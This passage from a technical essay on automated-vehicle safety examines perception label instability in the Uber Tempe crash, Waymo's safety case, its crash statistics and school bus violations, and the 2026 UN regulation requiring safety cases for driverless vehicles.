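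However, the classifier could also have passed a robustness test. Such a test makes small changes to one recorded input, but the car moved 2 metres every tenth of a second, which can change the view of a person much more. A classifier can therefore be robust at each of two successive inputs and still label them differently.

Recorded data suggest that many label changes last more than a moment. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,118 hours of driving data from Lyft and found that 2.1% of road users changed label while the car observed them. One was a pedestrian right beside the car whom the system labeled as a car. Choosing the most common label over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of these cases. The system was also overconfident, giving its top label a probability of more than 90% on average,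 so low confidence would be an unreliable warning of error.

Engineers can instead require labels to be stable over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to motivate a formal logic for such requirements. One example requires every new object to receive a label within one second and keep it until the object disappears. A more lenient version requires the correct label in at least four of five pictures. Uber's system clearly violated the stricter requirement, which a computer can check on recordings without knowing the correct labels. But the check only works if each object keeps the same identity throughout. If the software gives an object a new identity with each new label, every identity has only one label and the check detects no violation.

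Even perfectly stable labels would not have made Uber's design safe. The result would have depended on which label the software kept:

- As a vehicle or bicycle, Herzberg would have had the goal of travelling along her lane, which is what the software predicted whenever it kept one of these labels for long enough.
- As an unknown object, she would have counted as stationary until she was in the car's path.
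- As a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, she would have had no goal. The software might have predicted her crossing from her measured speed, but only while it continued to label her a pedestrian.

Only the last label given to the pedestrian could have led to a correct prediction. But a classifier that labelled her a vehicle in every image would pass both the robustness test and the requirement for stable labels.

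Ivanovic and colleagues propose giving the predictor the probability of every label instead of only the most likely one. In their tests, this improved predictions when labels were uncertain, without reducing overall accuracy. It might not have helped in Tempe, where the predictor would have received probabilities for several labels that all led to the wrong prediction. The more direct remedy is to make prediction depend less on the label, as the first three requirements in the table do.

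### The operator and Uber's safety management

The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds to 1 second before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The contributing factors include Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by methamphetamine.

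The NTSB also blames Uber's inadequate safety culture. People tend to become complacent and supervise poorly when automation rarely fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Uber rarely checked the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, but the checks it did make in the eleven months to February 2018 found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones.

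In a safety case, these 18 violations would be a defeater of the claim that the operator will intervene in time. That claim was crucial because Uber relied on the operator to compensate for poor predictions, suppressed braking and the disabled Volvo system. The alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to support the claim.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will have faults, and said the risk they pose depends on the protections around them. It recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. The 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving makes such a system mandatory.

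### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a separate safety department.

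In a simulation of the crash, Uber's software from September 2018 identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. This is encouraging, but the simulation tested the software on the same crash that prompted many of the changes. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. That result applies only at speeds up to 25 mph. At 45 mph, a car needs more than three times the braking distance, so it has to react to objects much farther away.

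The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, require developers to submit safety assessments before testing, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. It recommended that Arizona review applications for such tests. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the recommendation to Uber was closed in April 2024, after another developer acquired Uber's self-driving division. The page lists no closing date for the recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona.

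## Waymo's safety case and its school bus violations

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its taxis have nobody at the wheel, whereas Uber's test car had an operator who was supposed to correct its mistakes. Waymo must therefore decide before each software release whether its cars are safe enough by themselves.

### How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

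The top claim of Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. This is weaker than a claim that nobody will be hurt, and it requires someone to decide which risks are reasonable. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes that the same principle is central to the car industry's main safety standards, including ISO 26262.

*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's approach as layered, credible and dynamic. The layers group hazards by whether they arise in the vehicle's architecture (for example, a sensor fails), its driving behaviour (it turns across another car's path) or its operation (a remote worker gives wrong advice). Waymo sets acceptance criteria for the hazards in each layer. Its Case Credibility Assessment checks whether the claims, arguments and evidence are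 reasonable and trustworthy. "Dynamic" means that the assessment continues after release. At release, safety is a prediction judged acceptable, and confidence in it is supposed to grow as the cars drive.

For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. It applied such a model after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The child ran out from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at about 17 mph before braking. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars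 are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo also publishes a comparison with human drivers, based on crashes it must report to NHTSA. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same areas and are weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most.

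| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals come from applying an exact Poisson method to those counts, treating the human rate as known. They are narrow enough to rule out chance, although the first row is based on only three crashes. The figures measure harm regardless of fault, because Waymo includes crashes its vehicles didn't cause.

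The intervals do not account for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does not correct the serious injury rate in this way, which probably makes that comparison less favourable to Waymo. The benchmark excludes freeways and does not adjust for the time of day.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million Waymo miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026),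 but its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Critics object more to how people use the crash statistics than to the calculations. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports Philip Koopman's view that such aggregate figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. The president of the IIHS thinks current data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion. Others point out that Waymo is compared with an average human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on actual traffic, and that nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers only.

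Waymo itself says that the comparison does not establish whether its system is safe enough, which is the job of the safety case.

### Cars that passed stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car pulling out of a side street and turning left around such a bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

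Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by early December and 23 by late January, many of them with cameras on its buses. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. None of the school bus incidents that Waymo and the districts reported in this period involved a collision. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explained the violations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed on 10 December 2025. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After this, the system sometimes classified a car stopping or stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

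The recall report links the fault to an interaction between prediction and a rule about giving way. It does not establish whether a learned component made a wrong prediction or the system responded wrongly to a reasonable one. The form's separate field for describing the cause is blank.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Its engineers identified the problem in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes avoiding obstruction over staying still for a school bus. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault but does not say in the report whether the rest of Austin's 19 incidents had the same cause. Any Atlanta incident before the August release must have had a different cause.

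### After the update

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight on an Austin road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did.

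This sequence differs from the one in the recall report because the car requested help and received a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the car needed to request help or why the worker answered incorrectly, and it has not determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so the final report could appear in early 2027.

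In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the software update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the update failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing.

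Without that total and the number of bus encounters, outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped. The fault was active for about nine school weeks before the update was complete, and much more time has passed since. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. A lower rate would support Waymo's statement that its cars have improved, but not a claim that they reliably wait for school buses.

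### Why safe miles say little about school buses

Strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is almost no evidence that they wait for school buses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets a school bus with its stop arm out once every 1,000 miles, and that one in 1,000 illegal passes injures a child. A car that ignored every such bus would injure one child per million miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes would rise from 0.67 to 1.67 per million miles, still 56% below the human rate of 3.77. The average could therefore look excellent even if the cars never stopped for school buses.

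Testing the rule requires counting encounters instead of miles. About 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the car wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000 buses. In this example, that takes 3 million miles. But the car might fail only in a particular situation, such as when other cars are driving past the bus. If that situation makes up one in 100 encounters, showing the same limit for it would take 300 million miles, more than the 271.3 million in Waymo's crash comparison.

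The software would also have to stay the same throughout. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, but the fault appeared with the software release of 20 August, so it could not have been found during those miles.

### A school bus rule that testers can check

Unlike "pedestrian", an extended stop arm is easy to define, and engineers can write the requirement in the temporal logic that researchers use for other traffic rules:

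G( signals_active ∧ rule_applies ∧ could_stop → ¬pass_bus )

G( signals_active ∧ has_stopped_for_bus → standing_still )

The first formula requires that the car never passes a bus with active signals. The second requires that once the car has stopped for the bus, it stays still until the signals end. The car in the first known event violated only the first formula, because it slowed to 5 mph without stopping. The car in the January incident violated both. The second formula is useful for a run-time monitor because a stopped car violates it as soon as it moves, before it reaches the children.

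Each term needs a definition. "Signals_active" could run from the moment the stop arm starts to extend until it has fully retracted. For its investigation, NHTSA also counts passing a bus that is preparing to load passengers or finishing. "Rule_applies" depends on local law, since many states exempt oncoming traffic on the far side of a median. "Could_stop" excludes cases where the signals come on too late for the car to stop. At 35 mph, with a response time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 38 metres.

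The specification must also rank this rule against others, since an ambulance behind the car might need it to move. Waymo's update changed a ranking of the kind found in a rulebook, putting the school bus rule above the duty not to obstruct traffic.

In simulation, testers could then vary the direction of approach, the number of lanes, the pattern of the lights and the behaviour of other drivers. They should also deliberately insert errors, such as a false prediction that the car is blocking the bus or a wrong answer from a remote worker. If the car still waits, the claim no longer depends on knowing every cause of those errors. Testers would have to repeat these tests for every release, because the August change did not alter the school bus rule itself.

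The specification should also cover the remote worker. NHTSA's request to Waymo defines the system under investigation as including related systems "on or off the vehicle". One possible requirement is that a single "No" from the remote worker cannot clear the car to proceed while its cameras detect an extended stop arm. The car would sometimes wait longer than necessary, but that is much less harmful than driving past a child.

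### When a violation should reopen the safety case

In a safety case, the 22 September event is a rebutting defeater of the claim that the car waits for school buses. The January incident is an undercutting defeater of a later argument that correcting the priority between two rules is enough to make the claim true. Confidence in a safety case should therefore be able to fall as well as rise after release.

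Developers can decide in advance how to respond to such an event. After a single confirmed violation, they could suspend the claim, search for similar events and restrict the cars until they have tested a fix. Bus-mounted cameras are valuable for this search because they do not depend on the car's perception. The records of a car that failed to recognise a stop arm may not show a violation. The 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving requires reporting from everyday service.

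Waymo monitored its fleet, and found and corrected the original fault within eight weeks. The dispute is about how it should have operated the cars in the meantime. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would comply. The district said Waymo refused its request.

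Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, argued that the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters safely every week and do better than human drivers, citing more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Suspending the service would also move some passengers into human-driven cars, which crash more often. But the number of human violations is hard to interpret without knowing how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each encounter a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters its cars had.

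Waymo has accepted temporary restrictions for other faults. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy for software that could drive into standing water on faster roads. It also restricted freeway driving after its cars risked entering closed freeway construction zones. Waymo could have set a similar restriction around school buses, at least on routes and at times known to the district. The case for doing so grew stronger when violations continued after the update, because Waymo could no longer assume that it had found every cause.

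### Plans for federal rules on driving behaviour

In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, announced plans for federal requirements on how automated vehicles behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Morrison wants the standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle complies. The agency planned to start by asking the public and the industry for comments, and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

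The plan is part of a wider effort to put more self-driving cars on the road. In June, NHTSA had also proposed no longer requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

Waiting for a school bus would be a natural competency to include, since the correct behaviour is clear and a test can be scored pass or fail. A fixed test on a closed track could still miss both known failures. The 2025 fault appeared only in certain encounters after a software change. In January 2026 the car stopped correctly, but a remote assistant in another state then told it that the signals were not active. A useful standard would have to vary the encounters, cover remote assistance and require retesting after relevant updates.

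## The 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. Their central requirement is a safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its driving system is safe. An assessor must then decide whether the argument holds.

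The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, so they would cover Waymo's taxis but not SMIRK, which only assists a driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database that summarises documents from the negotiations, lists goods vehicles, light four-wheelers and passenger vehicles (including buses) among the categories covered.

### Two instruments and their dates

The forum adopted two parallel texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a government approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while a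 designated assessor reviews it under Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would then take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or said they will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected wait of about a month, which conflicts with the formal notice.

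The June vote established the Global Technical Regulation, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of the regulation, or to explain in writing why it can't. China's delegate said in January that the country's national rules follow the draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (automated driving system) (2026).

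### What a manufacturer has to show

The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. The comparison with a human driver is a weaker standard than it sounds, because nobody has measured how often a competent and careful driver crashes. A guidance proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. Under the proposal, manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, for example with a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour, and no method is presumed better than another. Waymo's published crash rates would not show whether its cars meet the standard, because they compare the cars with average drivers.

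The manufacturer also needs a safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and auditors check it. Uber's self-driving division had no safety management system before the Tempe crash.

The performance requirements distinguish ordinary, critical and failure situations. In ordinary traffic, the vehicle must follow traffic rules without unreasonably disrupting other people. Under British guidance proposals summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a car may still join a main road even if others must slow down slightly. The vehicle also needs a way to respond to a police officer who tells it to pull over or avoid a road, possibly with help from a remote worker. When something fails, the vehicle must be able to reach a "mitigated risk condition", for instance by stopping.

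The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation counts only if the manufacturer can show that it is credible. A late amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The image generators used to verify TaxiNet-style systems would need the same documentation.

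After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report certain occurrences and store data for investigators. The same amendment made it mandatory to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, such a recording would have covered all 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact.

A separate guidance document, still in draft, is meant to explain these requirements without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

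### Why the drafters relied less on fixed tests

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an earlier rule for fully automated vehicles, already supplemented tests with the manufacturer's documentation because the systems are so complex.

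A fixed test works well for a seat belt because crash forces are similar across cars. But an automated vehicle can encounter an enormous number of situations, and developers can tune it for the few in a published test. SMIRK would probably have passed a standard braking test with one pedestrian dummy, even though its filter often rejected the road worker. A new software release can also make an earlier pass out of date, as Waymo's did with school buses.

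One drawback of safety cases is that two assessors may judge the same one differently, whereas a fixed test should give them roughly the same result. The texts keep some independent testing, called confirmatory testing, in which the assessor checks a sample of the manufacturer's claims.

### Following one requirement: a blocked camera

The requirement to fall back safely after a failure shows what an assessor might expect to see. Suppose mud suddenly covers the front camera of a driverless taxi travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow the regulation and the guidance proposals.

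The safety case must first describe the response to the failure. The late amendment to the Global Technical Regulation lists several possible responses, including redundancy, different kinds of system that back each other up, fallback operation and switching off the automated driving. Our manufacturer claims that the taxi brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops within the 60 metres of road that the camera had shown to be clear.

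Braking takes 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres, which leaves 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for the taxi to detect the mud. If a neural network detects blocked lenses, the claim therefore depends on a component specification that the network must report the blockage within 1.5 seconds. If it takes two seconds, the taxi needs 67.5 metres to stop. The argument also needs a side claim that a radar will detect anyone who steps into the road in the meantime.

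The manufacturer must then test the fallback sufficiently. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission proposed guidance on what "sufficiently" means. Under this proposal, manufacturers should explain why they chose their scenarios and justify how many they ran. The Commission's revision removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. This is unfortunate, because thirty successful runs with a muddy camera would be as weak as evidence as SanDRA's thirty runs without a collision.

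The assessor then looks at coverage. Under another of the Commission's proposals, coverage depends on the surroundings, the driving skills involved, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, considered together because none is enough alone. For example, tests on an empty straight road would provide little evidence of how the taxi copes when mud hits the lens halfway through a left turn.

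Finally, the assessor can choose confirmatory tests based on the system's description and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be virtual if the simulator is suitable, and they may take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. A good assessor would use these tests to look for defeaters. For example, if the simulator can only black out the whole image, a half-covered lens remains untested, and the network might treat the clean half as a normal view. The assessor could test this by smearing mud on part of a real lens.

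If the taxi hits something during any of these tests, a proposal from the engineering society SAE would require the manufacturer to find the root cause. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

### What the rules ask of learned components

Nothing in this chain requires the manufacturer to prove anything about a neural network. The 1.5-second specification arose because the manufacturer's own argument depended on it. NHTSA's summary of the draft lists six groups of provisions: driving performance, interaction with users, the manufacturer's management, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring. All six concern the whole driving system or its manufacturer. The texts therefore seem to leave the manufacturer largely free to decide whether to write specifications for modules, measure local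 robustness or set requirements for training data.

The manufacturer would have to connect any robustness proof to a claim about the vehicle through the four steps in the first section, and an assessor could reject it if any step were missing.

The closest thing to a data requirement is in the Commission's guidance proposal, which says that the other road users in tests should represent a sufficiently broad range of real behaviour and characteristics within the operational design domain. An assessor could use this to ask about wheelchair users. But the proposal applies to the tests, and a network can be trained on very different data. The definition of a road user is also unsettled. The group Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked in response whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

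In 2025 Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI because approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*, 2025). The group's draft lists risks at each stage, from specification and training data to verification and use on the road (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*). It offers illustrative practices instead of binding limits, and the formal version is due in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An earlier draft noted that current rules may need to be evaluated because AI has particular testing and updating requirements.

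Models like SimLingo, which use one network to go from camera input to planned path, widen the gap. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of how the rules should treat them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan cited limited insight into the models' decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the root cause of an accident. The difficulty in finding root causes conflicts directly with SAE's proposal on collisions during testing. Investigators of the Tempe crash had separate parts to examine. Without these, a manufacturer might be able to say only that it retrained the model and that the collision no longer occurs in simulation.

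Britain has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. A supplier could then avoid repeating the whole assessment for every car model. Britain warns in its paper that the requirements are hard to split and that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker. Differences between vehicles are also a problem, since a planner approved for a car with strong brakes would follow too closely in one with weaker brakes.

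### California, Britain and the technical standards

California's rules of April 2026 also require a safety case. They apply to companies seeking a permit to test or operate driverless vehicles there, whereas an approval under Regulation 185 covers a vehicle type and can also be valid in other countries. The permit lets the state act directly against the operator, which matters when the fault lies in remote assistance or route choice.

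Britain's draft safety principles use nearly the same benchmark as the UN, a "careful and competent" driver. They are based on the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which adds a second aim, that automated vehicles should make British roads safer overall. A fleet could meet this aim without meeting the benchmark. For example, a fleet that crashes half as often as the average driver would improve road safety if it replaced average drivers, but it could still be less safe than a careful and competent driver.

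Technical standards give more detail on components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety case should address, including machine learning, but sets no minimum level of performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full ISO standard. It treats robustness as one of several properties that may matter for safety, and the developer derives the actual requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a similar process for driving features. Engineers analyze the safety of the AI system, derive new requirements for data, design and tests, and check them on the AI system and again after integrating it into the larger system.

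Aviation regulators go furthest in asking for evidence about the network itself. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to define the operating conditions of the learned component, show that its data are complete and representative, and verify that the trained model is stable under small changes and robust in adverse conditions. The agency opened consultation on a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. A developer of TaxiNet would have to supply robustness evidence under the agency's approach, but that evidence alone would not show that the aircraft will stay on the taxiway.

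### Can an assessor challenge the argument?

There are good reasons for the flexible approach. Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* describes the regulation as technology-neutral and performance-based, which leaves room for new designs. A company with separate modules can present contracts between them, while one with a single network can rely on closed-loop tests and an independent checker. Requiring a certain robustness radius would burden both companies and, as the adversarial training of the Jackal robot suggests, might favor the wrong network.

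The approach depends on assessors who can find weaknesses in an argument that the manufacturer has spent years preparing. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may demand audits or further tests, but they need to know which to request. The manufacturer has the data, the simulator and most of the people who understand the network. Sweden's delegate said in March that authorities still need clarity on how to assess the use of AI.

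Under mutual recognition, if one authority accepts a weak safety case, other countries may have to accept the vehicle. Switzerland asked whether a provision on authorities' competencies also applied to authorities that receive an approval, and Britain replied that it applied only to those that grant one. Manufacturers can therefore look for a lenient authority, and the Commission has since proposed harmonising the audits.

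The texts also have gaps. In October, Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The drafting group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first version did not address. That omission is serious, given the remote worker's wrong answer to a Waymo car in Austin. Britain has suggested possible requirements for how a vehicle behaves when expected remote support does not arrive, which was not the problem in Austin.

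Monitoring could make up for some mistakes at approval if it detects problems before people get hurt. The Commission tested possible warning signs on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. False alarms remain a problem because crashes are rare. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, an indicator that flags 80% of crashes and 10% of normal driving raises more than a thousand false alarms for each crash it catches.

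Such an indicator would also miss a car that passes a school bus at a comfortable distance from everyone. SAE proposed counting a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. In the school bus case, a manufacturer could cite thousands of correct stops and no injuries, and an authority would have to decide whether that record shows the risk is reasonable. The Commission's proposals for the next phase explicitly link such findings to corrective action and a review of the approval.
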